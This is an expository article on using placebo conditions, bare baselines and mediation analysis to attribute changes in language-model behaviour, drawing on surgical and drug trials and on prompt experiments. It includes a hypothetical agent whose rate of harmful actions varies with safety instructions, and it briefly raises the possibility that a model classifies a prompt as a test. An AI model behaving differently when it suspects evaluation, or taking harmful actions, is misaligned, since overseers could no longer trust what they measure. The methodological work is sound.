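# Placebo Conditions and Mediation Analysis for Attributing Changes in AI Behaviour

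## The problem of attributing a change in a model's behaviour

Placebo conditions and mediation analysis are two methods for finding out why an intervention changes what an AI system does. Researchers in medicine, psychology and statistics developed them for studies of people, and others now apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These methods are needed because an intervention on a model nearly always changes several things at once. A developer who adds a paragraph of safety advice to a model's input also makes the input longer, alters its tone and pushes the user's question further down. If the model then behaves better, the advice may be the cause, but a paragraph of the same length about something else might have had the same effect.

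Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, ran into this problem with a small language model trained only on about 92 million words of French. To help it with English test items, they put a list of French–English word pairs before each one. The items came from three standard tests: BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage; RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another; and MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Scores seemed to rise by 5 to 9 percentage points, as if the model had used the word pairs to understand the English.

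The comparison was flawed because the runs with word lists used a French answer template and the runs without them used an English one. The scoring compared the probabilities the model gave to single answer words, so changing the language of those words could change the score by itself. Wasserman and Beauchemin therefore repeated the test with the French template throughout, under four conditions: no list, a list of relevant word pairs, an equally long list of random pairs unrelated to the item, and a list of tautologies that paired each English word with itself and so translated nothing.

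| Task (% correct) | No list | Relevant pairs | Unrelated pairs | Tautologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 45.2 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| RTE | 54.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| MNLI | 32.2 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.0 |
| Mean | 43.8 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 45.4 |

Most of the original gain disappeared when the template changed. Relevant pairs now added 2.33 points to the mean, unrelated pairs 2.60 and tautologies 1.60. Wasserman and Beauchemin conclude that the meaning of the lists is irrelevant and attribute the remaining gain to "structural prompting noise".

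The figures are too coarse to prove that the translations contributed nothing. RTE scores did not change, so the pattern comes from only two tasks, and the gap between relevant and unrelated pairs comes from BoolQ alone. A model that answered yes to every BoolQ question would score about 62 per cent, well above all four conditions, which suggests that the scores had little to do with understanding the passages. The authors also describe the analysis as post hoc, and they found that two builds of the model from nominally the same recipe differed by 4.9 points on this kind of test. All four conditions ran on one build, so this variation does not directly affect the comparison between them, but another build might have shown a different pattern. Still, the only evidence that the model had used the vocabulary was the rise in its scores, and lists with no useful vocabulary produced about the same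 rise.

### How interventions reach a model

A language model computes its output from its input text and its weights, which are the numbers set by training. Each layer of the model produces intermediate numbers called activations. An intervention can change the text, the weights or the activations.

A system prompt is text from a developer that the model processes before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, every conversation in the Claude apps starts with one, which supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. Retrieved documents also enter as text, when a search program selects passages from a collection and pastes them into the input beside the question. An agent, which is a model that works through a task in steps and calls tools, also receives error messages and tool results as text in its input.

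Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a new, usually much smaller set of examples. A variant that needs less compute trains only an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Activation steering adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activations while it runs, to shift its behaviour without changing the input or the weights.

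The side effects depend on where the intervention is made. Text takes up space in the context and has a position and a tone. Training can disturb abilities unrelated to the training task. When Wasserman and Beauchemin fine-tuned all the weights of their French model on BoolQ, its score on a French grammar test fell from 83.53 to 83.36 per cent, whereas adapters left it at 83.53. A steering vector perturbs the model's computation whatever its direction.

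### Form and content

The content of an intervention is the part hypothesised to change the model's behaviour. Its form is everything else about it, such as its length, layout, tone, position and the mere fact that something changed. In the dictionary experiment, the content was the translation of words relevant to the item, and the form was a block of word pairs at the top of the input.

This distinction has a precedent in the philosophy of medicine. Adolf Grünbaum separated the "characteristic" features of a treatment, which, according to a theory, produce the cure, from the "incidental" features that accompany them. Blease (2018), in *Psychotherapy and Placebos*, gives the example of the antibiotic amoxicillin, whose chemical formula is characteristic, while the colour of the pill, the bulking agent and the price are incidental. Few would dispute that classification, but Howick (2016),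 in *The relativity of ‘placebos’*, uses acupuncture to show how much the classification depends on theory. Someone who believes that needles relieve back pain only at the points named by traditional Chinese medicine can use needles at other points as the placebo. Someone who believes that any insertion helps needs a sham needle that only appears to pierce the skin. A practitioner who thinks that pressure on the skin is enough would count even the sham needle as a treatment.

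Whether a feature of a prompt counts as form or content also depends on the hypothesis being tested. If a study tests whether medical facts in the input improve a model's diagnoses, a courteous tone is form, and both conditions should have it. If the study tests whether politeness improves the answers, the tone is content, and the experimenter has to remove the courtesies from the control prompt while keeping the facts. A claim that "the content made no difference" therefore has no definite meaning until the hypothesis is stated.

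Even then, some features are hard to classify as content or form. One example is the order of steps in a prompt that sets out a repair procedure as a numbered list. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends numbered lists or bullet points where the order or completeness of steps matters, so the layout itself can carry information. If the hypothesis is that the sequence helps, order is content, and a good comparison keeps every step and the numbering but shuffles the steps. If the hypothesis is that the individual steps help, order is form, and the placebo should preserve it. This is impossible, because replacing the steps with irrelevant sentences leaves a numbered list but no procedure to order. Any choice of filler has this problem, so the experimenter can only claim an effect for the steps and their order together.

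A related difficulty is that a warning's length can signal its importance. Suppose that a system prompt spends three hundred words on the danger of deleting files and a line on everything else. A human reader would infer from the proportions that deletion matters to the developer, and a model trained on human writing may respond to the same cue. If the hypothesis is that the detailed instructions cause the change in behaviour, length is part of the form that a placebo should match. But a placebo of three hundred words about date formats would match the length while emphasising date formats instead of deletion. A closer match would repeat the bare instruction not to delete files until it reached three hundred words. Comparing this placebo with a one-line version of the warning would then show how much the emphasis adds.

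Cues of this kind seem to affect models. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with a plain "Use this tool when...", because prompts written to overcome the reluctance of earlier models can make these two use a tool too often. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), earlier Claude models sometimes needed instructions repeated. This is practical advice from a developer, not a controlled experiment, but in both cases only the prominence of the instruction varies.

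### Placebos, bare baselines and mediators

In an experiment, a placebo is a condition that imitates an intervention but leaves out the part being tested. The familiar example is a sugar pill. Blease calls the placebo in a clinical trial a "moving target" because each treatment needs its own, ideally identical to the treatment in everything except the factor that supposedly heals. When the treatment is a procedure, the placebo is usually called a sham. In sham surgery, the surgeon makes the incision but omits the step meant to cure. A sham tool for an AI agent might accept the agent's request and return a result with nothing useful in it.

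Experiments on language models use two main kinds of placebo. A matched placebo keeps the form of the intervention but removes its content, as the tautologies did in the French experiment. A mismatched placebo supplies genuine content that belongs to a different case, as the unrelated word pairs did by giving real translations of the wrong words. Both differ from the bare baseline, in which the model gets no intervention. The baseline must match the intervention condition in every other respect, and the original dictionary comparison failed to meet this requirement because the answer template changed along with the list.

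*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) turns these comparisons into a decision rule, in a study of small code-writing models that get another try after a program fails. Information about the error must first beat the bare baseline and then a placebo of the same form. If it beats only the baseline, İşcan attributes the gain to form. The placebo for a prompt that describes the error is a prompt stripped of task-relevant information, and the placebo for an adapter trained on error information is an adapter trained on data that assign the errors to the wrong tasks. Every condition gets four attempts per problem, because additional attempts raise the chance of success whatever the prompt contains.

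A placebo condition for a language model can be justified as a control for the things that accompany the content, without ascribing expectations to the model. Placebos can serve the same purpose in medicine, although there the word suggests that patients feel better because they expect to. Howick gives expectation a special role in the definition, but also points out that placebo injections are useful in trials on unconscious patients, who have no conscious expectations. The injections help to rule out effects of the needle, the bulking agents and the experimenter's enthusiasm.

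A placebo is also not always inert, and an active one can make a working drug look useless. Howick recalls that trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs once used olive oil capsules as the placebo, before there was evidence that olive oil itself lowers cholesterol. Howick counts a feature of a treatment as characteristic only if it brings a benefit beyond a legitimate placebo in a well-controlled trial, so the classification may change after the trial. An experimenter writing a placebo prompt has to choose what to remove before the first run, without that evidence, so the hypothesis must determine the choice. The experimenter also needs to check whether the filler has effects of its own.

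A mediator is a variable that the intervention changes and that in turn changes the outcome. The textbook chapter *Improvement due to nonspecific effects of intervention* gives an example from speech therapy. A therapist teaches the parents of a late-talking toddler to communicate differently, in the hope that the child's language will improve. The parents' way of talking is the mediator. If the child improves although the parents talk as before, the benefit probably came from something general, such as the attention of a professional. If the parents change how they talk but the child does not improve, the therapy has changed the mediator without producing the intended outcome.

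Every computation between a neural network's input and output is a candidate mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that refuses a request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on a superficial correlate such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The two mechanisms may produce the same refusals on the requests a researcher tests, but Mueller and colleagues consider the one based on toxicity far more likely to generalise safely to new requests. Mediators can also be visible in a model's output, as with the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

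### What the two methods can answer

Placebo conditions test whether an intervention's content matters. The experimenter compares the full intervention with its placebo and attributes the difference to the content. This assumes additivity, meaning that the content would have the same effect without the form. Mediation analysis examines how an intervention produces its effect, by dividing the effect into a part that passes through a chosen mediator and a part that does not.

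Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Suppose that a safety instruction reduces harmful answers and an equally long instruction about punctuation does not. The content then matters, but it may have led the model to weigh the harm or to classify the prompt as a test. Conversely, a researcher could trace an effect to a group of activations without learning whether the instruction's content or its mere presence triggered them.

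Whether an intervention is worth using often depends most on its costs and how it compares with the bare baseline. *A Systematic Review of the Effect of Expectancy on Treatment Responses* notes that many acupuncture trials find no significant difference between real and sham needling, while both do better than no treatment. A patient might sensibly accept either. The comparison with the sham matters more to whoever has to decide which parts of the treatment to teach and pay for. The textbook chapter argues that there is no point in speech therapists spending hours on individual assessment and goal-setting if warmth and encouragement achieve the same.

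An instruction can also work as intended and still do more harm than good. The system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, used to tell the model to write no comments in code by default. The rule guarded against the incorrect comments that older models often wrote, but it was wrong for users who wanted documentation. Anthropic accepted that trade-off until newer models could do without the rule. For those models, the company removed more than 80 per cent of the prompt and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. That result justified the deletion without a placebo, at least for the kinds of task evaluated. It does not show whether the deleted lines had helped older models through their content or through the emphasis they added.

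## What the difference between a treatment and its placebo measures

An operation combines a specific repair with anaesthesia, incisions, aftercare and the patient's expectations. To isolate the effect of the repair, Moseley and colleagues, in *A controlled trial of arthroscopic surgery for osteoarthritis of the knee* (2002), randomly assigned 180 patients to one of two keyhole operations or a sham. The real operations were débridement, which removes damaged tissue, and lavage, which rinses out the joint. In the sham, the surgeon cut the skin and simulated a débridement without inserting the arthroscope. Two years later, average pain on a scale from 0 to 100 was 51.4 after débridement, 53.7 after lavage and 51.6 after the sham. Neither real operation did better than the sham at any point in the follow-up.

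A trial of heart stents had a less clear result. Doctors often treat angina, chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries, by widening the artery from inside and inserting a small mesh tube called a stent. In *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)*, published in 2018, 200 patients spent six weeks on adjusted medication and then underwent either this procedure or a sham. Exercise time rose by 16.6 seconds more in the stent group than in the sham group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data) of −8.9 to 42.0 seconds.

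*A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina* (Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 301 patients who had stopped taking angina drugs. The stent group exercised for 59.5 seconds longer than the sham group (interval 16.0 to 103.0) and had clearly milder symptoms. Rajkumar and colleagues had suspected that the drugs in the first trial left little angina for the stents to relieve. The result is consistent with this but does not prove it, because the two trials also differed in their patients and length of follow-up. Similarly, a safety instruction could make no difference when the system prompt already forbids the behaviour, but a large difference when it does not.

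### Adding an untreated group

Neither the knee trial nor the stent trials had an untreated group, so they could not show whether the sham itself helped. Patients often improve even without treatment. According to *Placebos in clinical care*, Henry Beecher overlooked this in a much-cited 1955 review, which measured the placebo effect by how much patients improved after a placebo. Comparisons of placebo with no treatment usually show modest effects. A Cochrane review of 234 trials found no major health benefits from placebos in general, only small and inconsistent effects on outcomes patients report themselves, such as pain or nausea.

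Language models do not recover with time as patients do, but researchers testing them can make an error similar to Beecher's. Suppose a researcher collects the prompts on which a model misbehaved and runs them again with a placebo added. Some of the original misbehaviour was due to chance, so the misbehaviour rate will probably fall even if the placebo does nothing. Running the same prompts again without the placebo shows how much of the fall is due to selecting those prompts.

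*Arthroscopic subacromial decompression for subacromial shoulder pain (CSAW)* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2018) randomised 313 patients with shoulder pain to an operation that removes a bone spur and soft tissue, a placebo operation in which the surgeon only inspected and rinsed the joint, or no treatment. After six months, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 48, where higher is better, were 32.7 for the real operation, 34.2 for the placebo and 29.4 for no treatment. After adjustment for age, sex, initial score and hospital, the content effect (real operation minus placebo) was −1.3 points (interval −3.9 to 1.3), and the form effect (placebo minus no treatment) was 4.2 points (1.8 to 6.6).

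The form effect here may reflect several differences between the groups. Both surgical groups received physiotherapy afterwards and the untreated group did not, and the untreated patients knew that they had had no operation. Beard and colleagues mention both a placebo effect and the physiotherapy as possible explanations. The content effect is also uncertain, because by six months 23 per cent of the patients assigned to the real operation and 42 per cent of those assigned to the placebo had not received it. Beard and colleagues analysed all patients in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, which preserves the randomisation but tends to understate any real difference between the operations.

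### What carries over to language models

In medicine, a placebo also keeps patients and staff from knowing who received the treatment. Rajkumar and colleagues played music to patients through headphones, sedated them until they no longer responded to speech or touch, and kept the recovery staff from knowing which group each patient was in. These precautions matter because knowing the assignment can bias results. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* cites a meta-analysis in which estimated treatment effects were on average 13 per cent larger in trials with no or inadequate blinding, and the bias was worse for subjective outcomes such as pain.

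Researchers cannot blind a model to its treatment, because the treatment is text that the model has to process. Talking therapies have a similar problem, since clients know what the therapist talked about. Researchers can avoid telling the model that it is in an experiment, but it may still respond to a paragraph that is obviously out of place. If the model writes in its reasoning that a placebo of three paragraphs about date formats is irrelevant to the task, the placebo has introduced an oddity that the real instruction lacked.

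However, the people or models that grade the outputs can be blinded to the condition. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, states that blinding an external assessor is almost always possible. In a language model experiment, the experimenter can shuffle the outputs from all conditions and remove their labels. If an output quotes the model's safety instruction, the grader can still guess the condition, so the experimenter may also need to cut such quotations or check whether they affect the grades.

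Repetition is much easier with models than with patients. A surgeon cannot perform both the real and the sham operation on the same untouched shoulder, but a researcher can run a model on the same task under every condition. If the weights stay fixed and each run starts with an empty context, earlier runs do not affect later ones. The researcher can therefore compare conditions within each task, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks.

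### A fourth condition to test additivity

Statisticians describe such comparisons with potential outcomes, which are the results that one case would have under each of several conditions. Let Y(c, f) be the outcome for a task, where c is 1 if the content is present and 0 if it is absent, and f does the same for the form. E stands for the average over tasks. The total effect of the full intervention then splits into two parts:

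E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)] = E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + E[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

The first part on the right is the content effect and the second is the form effect. They always sum to the total, because the placebo outcome Y(0,1) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Additivity is a further claim:

E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] = E[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

An experiment with three conditions cannot test this claim because it has no measurement of Y(1,0), the content without the form.

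In a hypothetical experiment, a developer gives an agent three paragraphs of advice on avoiding harmful actions. For comparison, the developer runs the agent with three paragraphs about date formats, written in the same layout and tone. In another condition, the agent receives the advice as one plain sentence.

| Condition | Content | Form | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare baseline | absent | absent | 40% |
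| Matched placebo | absent | present | 31% |
| Full intervention | present | present | 28% |
| One plain sentence | present | absent | 30% |

Given as a plain sentence, the content lowers the rate of harmful actions from 40 to 30 per cent, a fall of 10 points, but it adds only 3 points to the effect of the form. A developer who saw only the first three rows would attribute 9 points of the 12-point fall to the form and 3 to the content, and might wrongly conclude that the advice hardly matters. The form likewise lowers the rate by 9 points alone but adds only 2 to the effect of the content. Because the two effects are not additive, there is no single answer to how much of the 12-point fall is due to the content. Averaging over the two orders in which form and content can be added would give the content 6.5 points and the form 5.5, but this split is a convention and does not correspond to any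 condition that was tested.

Overlap between the effects of the two texts could produce these figures. Suppose that in every hundred tasks the placebo prevents 9 harmful actions and the sentence prevents 10, with 7 actions prevented by both. Together they prevent 12. Either text is enough to make the agent pause on the 7 shared tasks, so whichever is added second appears to achieve little, preventing only 2 or 3 more harmful actions.

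The separate effects of the placebo and the sentence do not combine to give the full intervention's result, even as ratios, which sometimes combine neatly when percentage points do not. Adding points predicts a rate of 21 per cent, multiplying the rates' relative reductions predicts about 23 per cent, and multiplying odds ratios predicts about 22 per cent, all well below the full intervention's 28 per cent. A more serious reservation is that a plain sentence also has a length, a tone and a position, so this condition only approximates content without form. Its practical meaning is clearer, since one sentence comes within 2 points of the result of three paragraphs.

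Medical researchers disagree about whether drug and placebo effects add together. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, tested this with a balanced placebo design, which has four conditions. They caused jaw pain in healthy volunteers by injecting salt water, with or without the painkiller lidocaine, and told them either that the injection contained a painkiller or that it was only salt water. Each of the 46 volunteers who completed the study received all four combinations in random order.

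Lund and colleagues measured pain relief by the area under a curve of pain over time. The drug effect (lidocaine given in secret) was 4,653 units and the placebo effect (salt water described as containing a painkiller) was 1,626. These sum to 6,279, but lidocaine given openly brought 5,455. An ordinary trial, which subtracts the placebo result from the open drug result, would therefore put the drug effect at 3,829, about 18 per cent less than the drug's effect without expectation.

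The evidence for this shortfall is thin. Its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the same test on peak pain gave 0.065. The shortfall was larger in volunteers with larger placebo effects, but Lund and colleagues acknowledge that the two are related by construction, because the shortfall is calculated using the placebo effect. Their result supports the need to test additivity more strongly than it supports the claim that additivity generally fails.

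### The subtraction argument and its premises

A researcher may attribute the difference in effect between an intervention and its placebo to the intervention's content, and expect that content to have the same effect elsewhere. This inference assumes that the placebo has the same form as the intervention, contains none of its content, and adds nothing of its own. It also assumes that the effects of form and content are additive.

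A placebo text cannot match the intervention text exactly in form. İşcan's prompts for code repair keep the task and block layout fixed and vary whether the error information is true, but İşcan acknowledges that the number of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and the wording also differ. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* gives a formula for the general problem. If accompanying features contribute π_A in the treatment group and π_P in the placebo group, the difference between the groups is the treatment effect plus π_A − π_P. A defender of the method can reply that only features that affect behaviour need to match, and that an experimenter can check a doubtful feature by varying it within the placebo. If placebos of 200 and 300 words give nearly the same rate of harmful actions, a mismatch of ten words is unlikely to explain a difference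 in that rate between placebo and intervention.

The two sham operations show how hard it can be to leave all of the treatment's content out of a placebo. In the shoulder trial, the placebo surgeon still rinsed the joint. Someone who thinks rinsing relieves pain could object that the placebo patients received part of the treatment, which would make the full operation look less useful than it is. Moseley and colleagues avoided this by keeping the arthroscope out of the sham and testing the rinse separately. Beard and colleagues can answer that their hypothesis concerned the removal of bone and tissue, which makes rinsing part of the form. That answer is sound, but it limits their conclusion to the removal and leaves the value of rinsing open. A placebo prompt can also include some of the treatment's content, for example if strict rules about date formats lead an agent to infer that its operator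 wants caution.

Placebos that add effects of their own have been a particular problem in drug trials. Antidepressants cause side effects, and *Comparative efficacy of placebos in short-term antidepressant trials for major depression* describes evidence that clinicians use them to guess who is receiving the drug. Some trials therefore use an active placebo containing a substance that imitates the side effects, such as atropine, which causes a dry mouth. According to *Placebo and Side Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives*, patients on atropine did so much better than expected that investigators suspected it had psychoactive and painkilling effects. It is also unclear how much difference active placebos make. *Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomised trials* (Laursen, Nejstgaard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed trials that included both an active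 and a standard placebo. Its main estimate of the difference was imprecise, but two sensitivity analyses found a larger, statistically significant difference.

Filler text can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction by making the model worse, as happened in one trial of clinical prompts. In the invented example, suppose the paragraphs about date formats distract the agent and raise its rate of harmful actions by 2 points. An equally long but harmless filler would then give 29 per cent instead of 31, and the content effect would shrink from 3 points to 1. Comparing the placebo with a bare baseline reveals the problem only if the filler does more harm than the form does good. The comparison would not reveal it here, because the placebo still beats the baseline by 9 points. Testing several fillers on different subjects gives a better chance of finding it.

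A developer who will use the long version anyway can read the 3 points as the benefit of its content in that version. A researcher needs to assume additivity only to make a claim about the content in another setting, such as a shorter prompt. The fourth condition tests that assumption for one such setting.

### One treatment, many versions

A developer could write the advice and the placebo in many different ways. Hernán and VanderWeele, in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), discuss treatments that allow many implementations, such as "prevention of obesity". The effect of preventing obesity is ill-defined until someone specifies how to prevent it. Likewise, results from one wording of an instruction to "be careful" may not predict the effect of another.

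VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write the outcome as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k is the version of it. For example, a could be surgery and k the surgeon who performs it. If all versions give the same outcome, the researcher can ignore k. Otherwise, the overall effect of surgery is an average over the surgeons patients actually get, and it will change if the mix of surgeons changes.

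VanderWeele and Hernan point out that this average can still be the right quantity for health policy, because the most competent surgeon cannot operate on everyone. A developer, however, can send the best prompt to every user, so the effect of one exact wording is worth knowing for its own sake. The average matters when the claim is about a kind of instruction, such as "warnings reduce harmful actions", or when other people will write their own versions. Testing several paraphrases of the intervention provides evidence for such a claim, and the spread between paraphrases can also serve as a baseline for judging the size of an effect.

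Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, address the related problem of isolating one feature of a text, such as humour or factual error. Their readers are people, but the definition applies equally to a model that processes a prompt. They divide a text X into the feature of interest, a(X), which is either present or absent, and all the remaining language, aᶜ(X). The isolated effect is the average difference between the outcome with the feature and the outcome without it when the remaining language has the same distribution in both cases:

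τ* = E[Y(1, aᶜ) − Y(0, aᶜ)], with aᶜ drawn from the same distribution P* in both terms

Lin and colleagues contrast this with the natural effect, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the feature. For example, humorous film scripts also tend to express more positive emotion, so comparing them with serious scripts mixes the effects of humour and positive emotion. Comparing existing safety prompts with existing ordinary prompts would have the same problem, since the safety prompts may also be longer and sterner.

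Researchers who estimate an isolated effect from existing texts need a numerical summary of the remaining language, and Lin and colleagues show that anything relevant the summary omits can bias the estimate. A richer summary omits less, but it can be so detailed that certain values occur almost only with the feature, or almost only without it, which leaves little to compare. Lin and colleagues use the term "overlap" for the requirement that the feature could be either present or absent at any value of the summary. The numbered repair procedure discussed earlier violates this requirement.

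A matched placebo avoids most of this estimation by holding the remaining language nearly constant, but only for a single text. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, it measures the difference at one value of aᶜ, not the average over P*. The experimenter has to repeat the comparison with other surrounding texts to learn about the feature in general.

Matching also becomes harder once the model starts to act or converse. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who each talk to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist soon calms the exchange, while the troll escalates it, so the two people experience different amounts of incivility under the same assignment. Random assignment identifies the effect of the chatbot's instructions, but identifying the effect of the incivility itself requires further assumptions.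 Similarly, an agent's first action determines which error messages and files it encounters later. Comparing a treatment with a placebo matched at the start of a run measures the effect of the initial instruction on the final outcome, but later inputs may differ between the conditions in both form and content.

### Choosing one placebo or averaging over many

The dictionary experiment shows how much the measured content effect can depend on the choice of placebo. The relevant pairs of Wasserman and Beauchemin have a content effect of −0.27 points when compared with the unrelated word pairs and 0.73 points when compared with the tautologies. Both differences are too small to support a conclusion, but they have opposite signs.

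Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, propose averaging over many placebos. Political scientists often show one group of respondents a persuasive text and another group an unrelated text as a placebo. Porter and Velez found that published studies use such placebos inconsistently. They argue that researchers have no good basis for picking a placebo when they do not know which incidental effects it should control for. They therefore used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 5,000 placebo texts and tested them in two experiments with 2,975 participants in total.

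One experiment tested an argument against forgiving student debt. The other presented a planned Ku Klux Klan rally on a university campus as a matter of either free speech or public safety. In their supplement, Porter and Velez measure each text's effect on opinion against two baselines, the placebo texts and no text.

| Persuasive text | Effect relative to placebos | Effect relative to no text |
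|---|---|---|
| Free speech | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Public safety | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Student loans | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The choice of baseline changed the effects by at most 0.03 standard deviations, and this change was not itself statistically significant. It was still enough to move the public-safety text's effect from significant to non-significant, so two researchers with the same data and different baselines could have published opposite conclusions.

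Averaging over many fillers makes it less likely that one peculiar filler determines the result, and the variation between fillers shows how sensitive the result is to the choice. But averaging does not remove a fault that all the fillers share. Respondents judged the GPT-2 texts somewhat less likely than the real ones to be genuine news stories written by a person, and using 5,000 such texts does not correct this. A thousand random news items would also be a poor placebo for a safety instruction, because none of them instructs the model to do anything. For experiments on models, it seems better to generate many instructions that match the real one in length, layout and tone but cover subjects unrelated to the hypothesis. The experimenter still has to decide which subjects are unrelated, but can publish the rule for generating the texts so that others can check that decision.

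### How many runs a comparison needs

Small content effects are expensive to measure. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference, the approximate number of independent runs per condition is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two conditions. Telling 30 per cent from 10 per cent takes about 60 runs per condition, and telling 30 per cent from 25 per cent about 1,250. In the invented example, about 440 runs per condition would suffice for the form effect, the drop from 40 to 31 per cent. The content effect, from 31 to 28 per cent, would take about 3,600. Testing whether additivity fails by the 7 points in the example would take about 1,400 runs in each of the four conditions. An experiment large enough to show that an intervention beats the bare baseline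 can therefore be far too small to show whether it beats its placebo.

These numbers are valid only for independent runs, and repeated runs of one prompt are not independent cases. A thousand runs of a single task measure the rate of harmful actions on that task very precisely but give almost no information about other tasks. If outputs vary little between runs, as they do when the developer turns off random sampling, the repetitions add hardly any information even about that task.

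A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between tasks. With 25 tasks, 50 runs of each and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 10.8, so the 1,250 runs are equivalent to about 116 independent ones. Running the same tasks in every condition reduces this loss, because a task that is hard under the placebo is usually hard under the intervention too. But the effect of the content may also vary between tasks, and only more tasks can average that out. Beard and colleagues had the same problem with patients from the same hospital and accounted for it in their standard errors. A similar limit applies to the wording of the intervention and of the placebo, since running one filler on a thousand tasks still tests only one filler.

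### A null result and a demonstration of equivalence

Suppose the developer in the invented example had run each condition only 200 times. The observed gap of 3 points between placebo and full intervention would then have a 95 per cent interval from about −6 to 12. The developer would be wrong to report that "the content made no difference", because the interval includes both no effect and a reduction of ten harmful actions per hundred tasks.

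A commentary in the American College of Cardiology's *Objective Randomized Blinded Investigation With Optimal Medical Therapy of Angioplasty* (2017) called the stent trial too small for such an important question and left open whether a larger sample would have detected a more modest gain in exercise capacity. The knee trial supports a stronger conclusion, because its confidence intervals excluded any clinically meaningful difference between the real operations and the sham. Beard and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of 4.5 points on their shoulder scale would matter to patients, and the upper limit of their confidence interval for the real operation's advantage over the placebo was 1.3 points. That is good evidence against a worthwhile benefit, with the caveat that some patients never received their assigned operation.

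Showing equivalence requires a margin, which is the largest difference the researcher would treat as negligible, and a confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely within that margin. The researcher should set the margin before seeing the data. If two conditions both have a true rate of 30 per cent, showing that they differ by less than 5 percentage points takes about 1,440 independent runs per condition at 80 per cent power, using the usual pair of one-sided tests. A margin of 3 points takes about 4,000 runs per condition.

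Howick, Friedemann and colleagues (2013), in *Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?*, compared the size of treatment effects with the size of placebo effects in trials that had treatment, placebo and untreated groups. In a *Correction* (2016), they wrote that the two rarely differ by a statistically significant amount. This does not show that placebos usually work as well as treatments, because the trials in a comparison may have been too few or too small to detect a difference.

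## Experiments that remove the active part of a prompt

Some early experiments on language models removed the content of a prompt without calling the altered prompt a placebo. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another and varied the wording around the two sentences. In instructive templates, the question was, for example, whether the first sentence justified the second. In misleading templates, it was about something else, such as whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates added a remark about boiling bonito flakes, and null templates added no words.

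After a few labelled examples, models did about as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, and far worse overall with null templates. This looks like a large form effect and no content effect, although the examples may have made the instructions redundant by showing what the task was. Without examples, most models scored barely above chance, which left little room for any template to help. T0++, a model trained on many written instructions, was an exception. Its scores differed significantly between all the categories of template, although it still did well with some misleading ones.

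In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to the examples in a prompt. They gave 12 models prompts with 16 worked examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones, which lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes usually lowered it more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups they tried, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points in models that had to produce the label. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of text and the format.

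Random labels don't remove all the correct information, because in a task with two possible answers about half of them are right by chance. Min and colleagues therefore also tested examples in which every label was wrong. In three of four combinations of model and task type, these examples kept 92 to 100 per cent of the benefit of correctly labelled ones. In the fourth, performance dropped by nearly 10 per cent.

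### Removing labels and reversing them

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined these experiments and found that the labels did affect performance in some settings. A more revealing test reverses the labels, so that every positive review in the examples is labelled "negative" and vice versa. A model that follows these examples will score below chance when graded against the true labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that large models fell below chance, while small ones relied more on what they had learned in pretraining. The GPT-3 models fell only to chance.

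Random labels test whether a model needs the link between text and label, while reversed labels test whether it uses that link. A model that can already recognise a positive review can perform well without correct labels and still follow reversed ones. Similarly, if performance does not change when a placebo prompt removes the active content, the model may have ignored that content in the original prompt, or used it without needing it.

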